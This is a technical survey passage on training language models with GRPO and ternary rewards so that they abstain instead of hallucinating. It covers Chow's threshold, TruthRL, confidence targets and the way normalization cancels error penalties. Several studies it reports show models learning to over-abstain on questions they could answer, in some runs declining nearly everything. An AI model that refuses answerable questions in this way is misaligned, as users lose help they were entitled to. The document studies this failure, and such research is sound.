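In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with a similar reward on questions about who held a position or was married to whom at a given time. Their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model recognized unanswerable questions 20% more often than a version with supervised training alone. They also found a trade-off between abstention and overall accuracy, and had trouble finding the right share of unanswerable questions.

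### Chow's threshold

A ternary reward makes abstaining worthwhile on sound questions too, without anyone having to label the questions that the model can't answer. Let $p$ be the model's chance of being right if it answers. Answering earns 1 with probability $p$ and −λ otherwise, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better on average when

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

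This is Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analyzed when a recognition system should reject an input rather than risk an error. A penalty of λ = 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, λ = 3 at 0.75 and λ = 9 at 0.9. At λ = 0, the threshold is 0, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

Developers sometimes vary the reward for abstaining instead of the penalty for wrong answers. If abstaining earns $r$, the threshold becomes $(\lambda+r)/(1+\lambda)$. With λ = 1, setting r = 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, and setting r = −0.5 lowers it to 0.25.

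If $c$ of the group's $G$ responses are right, $w$ are wrong and the rest abstain, the group's mean reward is $(c-\lambda w)/G$. An abstention earns 0, so its mean-centered advantage is $(\lambda w-c)/G$. This is positive exactly when the share of right answers among the attempts, $c/(c+w)$, is below Chow's threshold, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This share serves as an estimate of $p$.

The next table gives an abstention's advantage under original GRPO in groups of eight, with λ = 1 for the ternary reward.

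| Right | Wrong | Abstained | Correctness-only reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | −0.58 | +0.44 |
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 | +2.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the effect of λ in some groups. The estimate of $p$ is also noisy. A model that is right 60% of the time should answer when λ = 1. But in a group with seven attempts and one abstention, there is a 29% chance that wrong answers outnumber right ones, which gives the abstention a positive advantage.

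### Penalizing errors in evaluations

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response on a test that rewards only correctness. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. They argue that hallucination persists largely because developers tune models to do well on such tests.

They propose penalizing errors in the main benchmarks and stating the penalty in the question. The question would include an instruction to answer only if more than, say, 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) Stating the threshold matters because a model trained on one unstated λ can learn only one level of caution, and no single level suits both a trivia quiz and a question about an elevator's load limit.

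Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models of 2025. Their simple remedy for hallucination was to have each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the remedy lowered every model's score (GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to 0.42), so a developer who judges by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the grading rules, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty.

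But stating the rules didn't make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. The proposal concerns how developers measure models, so these results don't show whether training with stated penalties would make them cautious enough.

### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the ternary reward in GRPO with λ = 1, which sets Chow's threshold at 0.5. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. A language model judged the answers.

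They compared this with several other methods. Plain supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the reference answers. R-Tuning does the same but replaces the answer with "I don't know" wherever all 256 sampled attempts failed. RLKF is an earlier reinforcement learning method for declining unknown questions. The closest comparison is GRPO with a correctness-only reward. It uses −1 in place of 0, as DAPO does, but this doesn't change the update. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG with retrieved documents, and its last column divides right answers by attempted answers.

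| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 51% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 59% |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% | 62% |
| GRPO, correctness-only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| GRPO, ternary | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

The correctness-only run shows the hallucination tax under GRPO itself, since accuracy rose by more than 11 points while abstention nearly disappeared. The ternary run's accuracy was 3.7 points lower, but it halved the wrong answers.

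Wei and colleagues explain the difference by the makeup of the groups. They count every group with an abstention and at least one right answer as discouraging abstention. This is true under a correctness-only reward, but under their ternary reward it holds only if right answers outnumber wrong ones. For example, the ternary reward encourages abstaining in a group with two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention.

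The paper's headline measure, truthfulness, is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This equals the average ternary reward at λ = 1, so every method is judged on a quantity that only TruthRL was designed to maximize. A model that always abstains scores 0. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged −38.7 without retrieved documents, so learning to answer only "I don't know" would have counted as a large improvement.

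Accuracy among attempts is a better test of whether a model knows its limits, because abstaining at random doesn't change it. If the correctness-only Llama model had abstained on a random 24% of questions, its share of right answers would have dropped by about 14 points and its share of wrong answers by 9. The ternary model's share of right answers was only 4 points lower than the correctness-only model's, and its share of wrong answers was 20 points lower. It therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

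A test on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, supports the same conclusion. The ternary model, trained only on factual questions, abstained on 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3%. However, Wei and colleagues give too much weight to TruthRL's 84.5% abstention rate on a subset of difficult questions. They describe these as questions that almost no method answered correctly, so a model that always abstained would look perfect on them.

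The caution also means fewer right answers when the model knows little. Without retrieved documents, the ternary Qwen model abstained on 68.5% of questions, averaged over the four sets, and got 18.6% right, compared with 28.6% for the correctness-only version. Some of this loss is unavoidable with a threshold of 0.5, because a model that declines questions it has a 30% chance of getting right also gives up the 30% it would have answered correctly.

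The gains were smaller for a stronger model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Its wrong answers on CRAG fell from 27.1% to 18.2%, and its accuracy rose by 2 points.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

Wei and colleagues also trained the Llama model with abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which put the threshold at 0.25 and 0.75.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
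|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 increased abstentions by 8.6 points and reduced right answers by only 1.1 points, so about 13% of the replaced answers were right, below the 25% to 50% expected under Chow's rule. Raising it to 0.75 increased abstentions by another 9.7 points and reduced right answers by 6.1 points, so about 63% of the replaced answers were right, within the expected 50% to 75%. With one run per setting this is only a rough check, but abstentions replaced poor guesses first and fairly good ones later, as they should.

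They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But this depends on their measure, which also gives 0 for abstaining. If the measure gave half a point for each abstention, the run with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

*TIAR* (2026) criticizes TruthRL for applying a threshold of 0.5 to every question, regardless of difficulty. It proposes an abstention reward that falls from 1 when all attempts fail, through 0 when half succeed, to −1 when all succeed. This strengthens the incentives on both sides of the threshold, but abstaining is still the better choice only when the chance of success is below 0.5. A fixed threshold already treats easy and hard questions differently, because the model is more likely to be right on easy ones.

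A grader's mistakes matter more under a ternary reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judging model with a rule-based check, the trained model abstained on 96.4% of questions and got the rest wrong. They attribute the difference to the judging model's finer assessment of answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an exact-match check can reject a valid answer because the reference list lacks that wording, which is one likely mechanism. If a model is right 70% of the time but the check accepts only 60% of its right answers, its answers are marked correct 42% of the time. That is below the 50% break-even point, so abstaining earns more reward on average, even on a question the model usually gets right.

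### Knowing its limits or only abstaining more

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the abstention reward for two smaller models on multiple-choice medical questions, again with λ = 1 and with groups of eight. Before training, the 2-billion-parameter Granite model abstained on 6.6% of questions and got 48% of its attempts right. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 7.3% and got 71% of its attempts right. The table gives the results after training.

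| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite abstained | Granite right among attempts | Qwen abstained | Qwen right among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 49% | 0% | 61% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 50% | 6.5% | 64% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 71% | 16% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | none attempted | 41% | 82% |

Larger rewards for abstaining made both models abstain more, and their accuracy on the questions they attempted rose, so the abstentions were at least partly selective. Granite, whose average accuracy was just under 50%, abruptly stopped answering most questions, including some it could have answered, when the threshold reached 50%. Qwen's accuracy on attempted questions exceeded its starting level only at the largest reward. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

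Random "I don't know" labels gave a different result. Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know", then applied the same kind of reward. As the abstention reward rose from −0.5 to 0, abstention rose from 3% to 73%, but accuracy on the questions the model attempted varied between 34% and 49% with no clear trend. The model learned to abstain more often, but not when to abstain. The random labels are a plausible cause, because they trained the model to say "I don't know" regardless of what it knew.

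Skipping the supervised step doesn't work if the model hardly ever abstains to begin with. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training, so almost no group contained an abstention to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25, it never abstained, although its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives the clearest case of a model abstaining without regard to what it knows. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so a penalty of 2.34 would put Chow's threshold at its average accuracy. It abstained on 1% to 3% of test problems with a quarter of that penalty and on at least 99% with four times that penalty, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A model that decided whether to answer each problem based on its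 chance of success would have kept answering many of those. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyzes how error penalties can lead to this kind of collapse.

Another way to tie abstention to individual answers is to reward the model for recognizing whether its answers are consistent. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, had the model write an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and treated "unsure" as abstaining. For each question, GRPO sampled ten responses, and a second model grouped the answers that meant the same. A response earned the confidence reward for saying "sure" if at least five of the ten agreed with its answer, or "unsure" if fewer did. A separate reward for right answers kept the model from giving the same wrong answer every time.

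They scored answering and abstaining separately, which shows whether a model is merely abstaining more. The answering score covers questions the original model got right, and the abstaining score covers questions it got wrong. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions outside the training data, their Llama model scored 82.6 for answering and 62.0 for abstaining. R-Tuning scored 47.7 and 51.5, and GRPO with a single confidence label per question scored 70.5 and 60.2. Since their model scored higher on both, the improvement reflects better choices about when to answer.

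On the dataset used for training, however, their model scored 67.1 for abstaining, while R-Tuning scored 79.6. Agreement between samples is also an imperfect sign of knowledge. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the confidence reward favors "sure", and only the reward for right answers can discourage the mistake.

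## How normalization changes the penalty for a wrong answer

Chow's threshold lets a developer set the level of caution through λ, but only if the size of λ affects the update. It does when advantages are only mean-centered. Dividing by the standard deviation as well weakens or removes this effect, because a larger λ also increases the standard deviation.

### Groups in which the penalty cancels

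Take a question that the model gets wrong every time it tries. Out of $G$ responses, $k$ abstain and earn 0, and the other $G-k$ are wrong and earn −λ. The group then has

$$\text{mean}=-\lambda\,\frac{G-k}{G},\qquad \text{std}=\lambda\,\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

An abstention's reward is $\lambda(G-k)/G$ above the group mean. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so an abstention gets an advantage of $+\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and a wrong answer gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) prove in *EchoSpec* that this holds for every positive penalty.

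In a group with one abstention and seven wrong answers, the abstention's advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38, whether the penalty λ for a wrong answer is 0.01 or 100. If λ = 0, all eight rewards are equal and the group produces no update. So in these groups the developer can turn the penalty on or off, but changing its size has no effect.

The size of the penalty also has no effect in a group of right and wrong answers with no abstentions, since normalization gives any two reward values the same advantages as 1 and 0. A group of right answers and abstentions has no wrong answer to penalize. The size therefore matters only in groups with all three outcomes.

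Even there, the effect is odd. The table shows a group with two right answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers.

| λ | Chow's threshold | Right, abstained, wrong (mean-centered) | Right, abstained, wrong (divided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | +0.80, −0.20, −0.30 | +1.73, −0.43, −0.65 |
| 1 | 0.50 | +1.25, +0.25, −0.75 | +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +2.25, +1.25, −1.75 | +1.26, +0.70, −0.98 |
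| 9 | 0.90 | +5.25, +4.25, −4.75 | +1.10, +0.89, −1.00 |

When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 9 lowers its advantage only from −0.90 to −1.00. The larger effect is on abstaining, which becomes almost as good as answering correctly. The gap between the advantages of a right answer and an abstention is exactly 1 at every penalty before the division, but after it the gap shrinks from 1.21 to 0.21 as the penalty rises. With a harsh penalty, training therefore does little to favor learning the answer over abstaining.

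Within a single group, dividing by the standard deviation scales all the advantages by the same factor, so at λ = 9 a wrong answer still lies nine times as far below an abstention as a right answer lies above it. The abstention's advantage also still changes sign at Chow's threshold. The threshold moves only when training averages over many groups. A group with a heavily penalized wrong answer has a large standard deviation, so the division shrinks its advantages the most, and the wrong answer counts for less than the developer intended.

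### When the model rarely answers

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues calculate how far the threshold moves. Let $a$ be the chance that a response attempts an answer, and $p$ the chance that an attempt is right. If $a$ is well below $1/G$, most groups contain only abstentions, and nearly all the others contain just one answer.

That answer gets an advantage of $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, because in both cases it is the only response that differs from the rest. The average push toward answering is then

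$$a\,(2p-1)\sqrt{G-1}$$

whereas mean-centered advantages give

$$a(1-a)\,\frac{G-1}{G}\,\big[(1+\lambda)p-\lambda\big]$$

The bracket in the second formula is the expected reward for answering, which is positive when $p$ is above Chow's threshold. The first formula is positive whenever $p$ exceeds 1/2, so the model trains as if the penalty for a wrong answer were 1, equal to the reward for a right one, even if the developer set λ to 2 or 20.

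With λ = 4.5, Chow's threshold is 0.82. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 4.5 = −0.65 on average, so the model should abstain. In a group of eight with one answer, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. The average is +1.06, so training makes answering more likely. Without the division, the advantages are +0.875 and −3.94, which average −0.57, and training makes answering less likely, as intended. The same reversal happens for every question with a chance of success between 0.50 and 0.82.

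Che and colleagues find that when answers are more common and groups are large, the division keeps Chow's threshold but makes the strength of the push nearly independent of λ. They calculated that for a question with a 30% chance of success, an answer rate of 5% and groups of 256, raising λ from 1 to 50 only about doubles the push against answering. With mean-centered advantages, the push would grow by a factor of 87.

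When the chance of success is between 1/2 and Chow's threshold, the two effects work against each other. Training makes answering more likely while answers are rare and less likely once they are common, so the answer rate settles on the order of $1/G$. If the model could set its answer rate separately for each question, then at λ = 4.5 it would never answer below a 50% chance of success, always answer above 82%, and answer in between at a rate determined by the group size.

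Group size can greatly affect how often the model answers. For the question with a 70% chance of success, enumerating the possible groups shows that the answer rate balances at roughly 70% with groups of eight and about 6% with groups of 64. The rate that maximizes expected reward is 0% in both cases. A developer who enlarged the groups to make updates less noisy would also make the model much more cautious on such questions, even if the penalty stayed the same.

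Che and colleagues checked the formula for rare answers by listing every possible group and weighting each by its probability. The result matched the formula to three decimal places for penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9. This check confirms the algebra but did not involve a language model.

They then used a real one, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with its parameters frozen. On top of it they trained a decision rule with four parameters, which took as input how strongly the model favored answering over abstaining on each trivia question. The answers came from a bank that they had graded in advance, so they could compute the push exactly and compare it with the theory:

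- In the middle range of answer rates, the push under the division should grow with the square root of the answer rate, an exponent of 0.5. They measured 0.507. For mean-centered advantages the prediction was 1 and the measurement 0.951.
- The point where the formula for rare answers takes over should fall to about a quarter of its answer rate when groups grow from 64 to 256. It fell by a factor of 3.79.
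- Below that point, changing λ made no difference to the push at any answer rate they tried.

These tests show that the formulas hold for a realistic mix of easy and hard questions, but they don't show a full language model learning to answer at 1/2 when the reward implies a threshold of 0.82. When Che and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters, they used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A real model also can't set its answer rate for each question separately. Most chat models start out attempting nearly every question, so the formula for rare answers applies only after abstention has become common.

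The successful TruthRL runs are also consistent with the theory, because they used λ = 1, where the effective penalty equals the intended one.

### When the penalty is tiny

For a model that usually answers, a small penalty leads to the opposite mistake, abstaining when it should answer. With λ = 0.1, a model with a 20% chance of being right should answer, since its average reward for doing so is 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12. Consider a group of eight with one abstention and seven attempts. In 21% of such groups all seven attempts fail, and the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as under a huge penalty. In the rest its advantage is negative but usually small (−0.14 with one right answer and −0.40 with two). The average is about +0.29, so training encourages abstaining. If advantages are only mean-centered, the average is −0.105, so training discourages it.

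Yang, Zeng and Li encountered this while training search agents, which look up information before they answer. Their agents could make up to four searches of a copy of Wikipedia. The passage with the answer was intact in some versions of the training corpus, and in others it was missing or surrounded by copies of a false claim, which they call echoes. A right answer scored 1 if the agent had found the original passage and 0.25 if it hadn't. Abstaining scored 1 when the passage was missing and 0 when the question was answerable. The penalty for any wrong answer was λ.

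With λ set to 0.1, an agent that had found the passage should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 9%. Within 50 training steps, the agents trained with standard-deviation normalization were abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable cases.

The agents failed often enough that this could have happened through groups in which every attempt failed. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 17% to 19% of the test questions correctly with an unaltered corpus. There were six responses per version of the corpus, and if each had an 18% chance of success, all six would fail 30% of the time. The agents may also have learned some of the abstention from the questions with missing passages, where abstaining earned full reward.

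They fixed this by subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by its standard deviation. They could then control the agents' behavior by adjusting λ. The next table shows how often agents abstained when the passage was missing.

| λ | Abstention with the passage missing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3% |
| 0.05 | 40.6% |
| 0.1 | 42.2% |
| 0.2 | 44.9% |

The extra caution had a price, as accuracy on the unaltered corpus fell from 24.7% to 20.9% over the same range.

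The full EchoSpec method adds supervised training on good search behavior before the reinforcement learning. A Qwen agent trained this way abstained on 37.6% of questions when the passage was missing and on 27.8% when it was intact. The runaway abstention was gone, but a ten-point difference is small for an agent that is supposed to notice whether it has evidence. A Llama agent trained the same way did better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0% respectively. Restoring the penalty lets the developer control how often the model abstains, but whether it abstains on the right questions depends on other factors, including how well it searches.

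### Stating the required confidence in the prompt

A developer who trains with one fixed λ can try another value if the model is too cautious or too bold. The loss of λ is harder to work around when a single model has to follow many penalties, as with explicit confidence targets, where the prompt states how sure the model must be before it answers. A target of $t$ corresponds to λ = $t/(1-t)$.

Wu and colleagues tried this with GRPO in 2025. They drew a random target for each training prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer to match, but the model made about as many errors regardless of the target. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once, and other researchers suggested that a single model lacks the capacity to do this.

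*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces the failure to the division instead. It reports how many different outcomes each group had during training. Groups with all three outcomes were rare from the start and became rarer, and groups with a single outcome eventually made up the majority. Most of the remaining groups had two outcomes, so the penalty canceled out. As a result, the updates barely depended on the confidence target stated in the prompt.

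They removed the division, but with mean-centered advantages, prompts with high targets can dominate the update, because the penalty for a target of 0.9 is 81 times the penalty for a target of 0.1. To limit this, they multiplied every reward for a prompt by $(1-t)^b$. With $b=1$, the reward is $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, so no penalty exceeds 1. Chow's threshold stays at $t$, because the multiplier is the same for all the responses in a group. Under original GRPO the multiplier would have no effect, because the division would cancel it. They raised $b$ steadily from 0 to 1 during training.

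They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 mathematics and trivia questions, using groups of eight and targets between 0 and 0.9. On eight benchmarks, the model abstained about 19% of the time with a target of 0.1 and about 49% with a target of 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. For comparison, they also trained a model with Wu and colleagues' method, which again produced nearly the same behavior at every target.

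Two further runs help isolate the cause. When He and colleagues restored the division and changed nothing else, the model's abstention rates at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 became almost identical again. When they ran the method of Wu and colleagues with groups of 16, using about twice the sampling compute, the model still didn't learn to follow the target. On the trivia questions, groups with all three outcomes soon disappeared even at this size. More of them survived on the mathematics problems, but the abstention rates still largely overlapped, so the scarcity of such groups can't fully explain the failure.

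Even without the division, when advantages were only mean-centered, the model failed to separate the targets with $b$ fixed at 1 throughout. The penalty for an error still varied ninefold between targets of 0.1 and 0.9, but this evidently wasn't enough for the model to learn from. With $b$ fixed at 0, the model separated the targets early, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training. A workable reward seems to need penalties that differ widely between targets at first and less later.

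The trained model follows the accuracy target but doesn't always meet it. When asked for 90% accuracy, it reached 81%. The largest shortfall, averaging 38 percentage points, was on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions. A 30-billion-parameter model had nearly the same shortfall there. On competition mathematics, its accuracy met every target. A plausible reason is that models are better at judging a chain of reasoning than at judging whether a half-remembered fact is true.

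The method had little effect on accuracy when the target was 0, meaning the model should answer every question. The 4-billion-parameter model got 57.4% of all test questions right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only to be correct. For the larger model, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Dropping the division isn't always this harmless. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for correct format. Averaged over five runs, the model used the right format 76% of the time with the division and 0% without it, while its accuracy hardly changed. Adding separate rewards together causes its own problems, so this is weak evidence about a ternary reward. Still, a developer who removes the division to restore λ should check that the model still learns everything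 else it is supposed to.

### Adjusting abstention after normalization

*TIAR* keeps the division and corrects for abstention afterwards. Its difficulty-based reward for abstaining equals one minus twice the share of correct attempts.

Using this number directly as the reward has a side effect, because every advantage depends on the group's mean and standard deviation. In the group with two right answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers, a third of the attempts are right, so the reward for abstaining rises from 0 to 0.33. At λ = 1 this changes all three advantages:

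| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Adjustment inside the reward | +1.35 | +0.58 | −0.96 |
| Adjustment after normalization | +1.51 | +0.63 | −0.90 |

Making the adjustment inside the reward reinforces abstaining partly by weakening the reinforcement of right answers. This happens on hard questions, where right answers are scarce and most worth reinforcing. Pan and colleagues, who developed TIAR, call this the coupling problem. *UCPO* (2026) also identifies a problem with adding uncertainty rewards to GRPO, which it calls the "Ternary Imbalance Problem."

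TIAR avoids the coupling by computing advantages from the ordinary ternary reward and then adding the adjustment only to the advantages of abstentions. The advantages no longer sum to zero, so on hard questions the adjustment raises the advantages of abstentions without lowering those of other responses. The adjustment also keeps its full size because it is added after normalization.

Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 656 factual questions and tested it on AbstentionBench, which has 31 datasets of questions, some of which a model should decline. They scored abstention by F1, which is high only if the model abstains on most of the questions it should decline and on few others. Putting the adjustment inside the reward lowered average accuracy by 0.76 points and raised F1 by 0.15 points compared with the plain ternary reward. These differences are small and come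 from one training run each, so they are weak evidence that the coupling does harm in practice.

Adding the adjustment after normalization gave a better F1 than the ternary reward on 17 of the 31 datasets, about what chance would produce if the methods were equally good. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6% and 72.7%. Reducing the adjustment to 0.3 of its size gave worse results than leaving it out, and on one dataset of recent facts accuracy dropped from 54% to 37%. Pan and colleagues conclude that a small adjustment destabilizes training. But training worked well both without the adjustment and with all of it, so variation between runs is at least as likely an explanation.

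TIAR also doesn't restore a penalty that the division has removed, because its adjustment assumes λ = 1. The derivation extends to other penalties, although Pan and colleagues tested only λ = 1. If $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that are right, the general adjustment is $\lambda(1-\hat p)-\hat p$, which is positive exactly when $\hat p$ is below Chow's threshold. Adding this after normalization would bring λ back into groups where it had canceled, but it would also make the advantages for abstaining very large when λ is large.

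## Groups in which every response scores the same

A group is degenerate if all its responses earn the same reward, which makes every advantage 0.

With rewards of 1 and 0, this happens if every response succeeds or every response fails. If each response succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
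| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 2.8% | almost 0 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) calculate the success rate below which most groups contain only responses with the same score. It is 16% for groups of four, 8.3% for groups of eight and 2.1% for groups of 32.

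The average success rate over a training set is a poor guide to how many groups will be degenerate. If the model succeeds 5% of the time on half the prompts and 95% of the time on the other half, its average is 50%, and 66% of its groups of eight are degenerate. If it succeeded 50% of the time on every prompt, its average would be the same, but only 0.8% of its groups would be degenerate.

Under a ternary reward, a group is degenerate if its responses are all right, all wrong or all abstentions. If the model is right with probability $c$, wrong with probability $w$ and abstains with probability $a$, a group of $G$ responses is degenerate with probability $c^G+w^G+a^G$. Under a correctness-only reward the probability is $c^G+(w+a)^G$, because wrong answers and abstentions score the same. For a model that is right 5% of the time, wrong 65% and abstains 30%, switching to a ternary reward cuts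 the share of degenerate groups of eight from 66% to 3%. If the model were still right 5% of the time but almost never abstained, the share would stay near 66%.

A reward model rarely gives every response in a group exactly the same score. When the scores are nearly equal, however, dividing by their tiny standard deviation can magnify meaningless differences.

### How common they are in practice

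*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on a standard GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight responses. In 58.8% of the run's 16,882 training steps, all responses in the group received the same reward. This share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates on 500 problems chosen for their medium difficulty. The share of degenerate groups ranged from 28% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to 45% for a 0.5-billion-parameter one. For a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, every response was wrong in 24.8% of groups and right in 15.2%. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35% of questions produced no advantage in runs with 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models.

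These figures all come from math tasks, and they could easily be higher in refusal training. If a chat model already refuses a harmful request 99.9% of the time, 99.2% of its groups of eight responses are degenerate.

He et al. also compared 245 training runs and found that the share of degenerate groups in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. But the runs differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect both the share of degenerate groups and final accuracy, so the correlation does not show how much the degenerate groups lowered accuracy.

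The share of groups with identical scores also overstates how much learning is lost, since mean-centered updates in groups of eight still average 7/8 of their full size. The main loss is the computing time spent on responses that don't contribute to training.

### What the missing update means

A degenerate group can be a success or a serious failure, and the advantages are zero either way.

| What all the responses do | Reward for each | What training misses |
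|---|---|---|
| Answer correctly | 1 | Very little |
| Answer wrongly | 0, or −λ | Nothing discourages the invented answers |
| Abstain on a question the model could answer | 0 | No attempt is there to reinforce |
| Refuse a harmful request | 1 | Nothing reinforces a good habit |
| Comply with a harmful request | 0 | Nothing corrects the failure |

Harsher penalties do not help, because eight compliant responses that each earn −100 are still tied. Groups in which every response is unsafe are therefore a particular problem for safety training.

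The all-refusing group is less worrying as long as its prompt stays in the training set. If other training makes the model refuse less reliably, some groups will start to include responses that comply, and a rare one gets a large negative advantage. The all-complying group can be corrected in this way only if the model sometimes refuses.

### What still moves the model

The model can still change when the reward signal from a prompt is zero, but Yu and colleagues point out that only the KL anchor guides those steps. If the model has started complying with requests that the reference model refused, the anchor pulls in the right direction, but weakly. Its pull on a token is $\beta(x-1)$, and $x$ is between 0 and 1 for wording that has become more common, so the downward pull never exceeds $\beta$. DeepSeekMath sets $\beta$ to 0.04, whereas each compliant response would lose 0.38 if one of the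 eight had refused.

Some developers add an entropy bonus to keep a model's output varied. It makes rare responses more likely whether or not they are good, so it could bring back a refusal or nonsense. Che and colleagues show that both an entropy bonus and the usual KL penalty lose their force as one behavior approaches 100% of responses. In a simple model where one adjustable score sets the refusal rate, the entropy bonus pushes toward refusal about a fiftieth as hard at a refusal rate of 0.01% as at 1%.

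Training on other prompts can still strongly change how the model responds to these prompts, because all prompts share the same parameters. Che and colleagues penalized errors while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of questions it knew and questions it mostly got wrong. Within ten steps, the model had nearly stopped answering the questions it knew, although it still got at least 94% of them right when forced to answer. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering.

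Aphale and Liu suggest that the optimizer itself is a further cause. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for different lengths of time and then trained each version with GRPO. The success rate of the version fine-tuned longest fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. By the formula, 85% of its groups were then degenerate. They propose that learning stopped, while leftover momentum and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, degraded the model further.

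Weight decay probably did not cause the decline. With the decay reported for fine-tuning and the learning rate used for GRPO, 400 steps would shrink the parameters by less than a millionth. The groups that still had mixed rewards are a likelier cause. The 85% is also calculated from test problems, not counted from training groups. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 did not help this version. Its best score (the chance of solving a problem within ten attempts) fell from 53% to 46%, though this was a single run with one penalty strength.

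### Discarding degenerate groups

When every response in a group scores the same, DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces the group with one from a new prompt. A test by He and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with three runs per method. Accuracy on MATH was 65.0% with GRPO and 68.3% with dynamic sampling, which needed 1.8 times as many responses.

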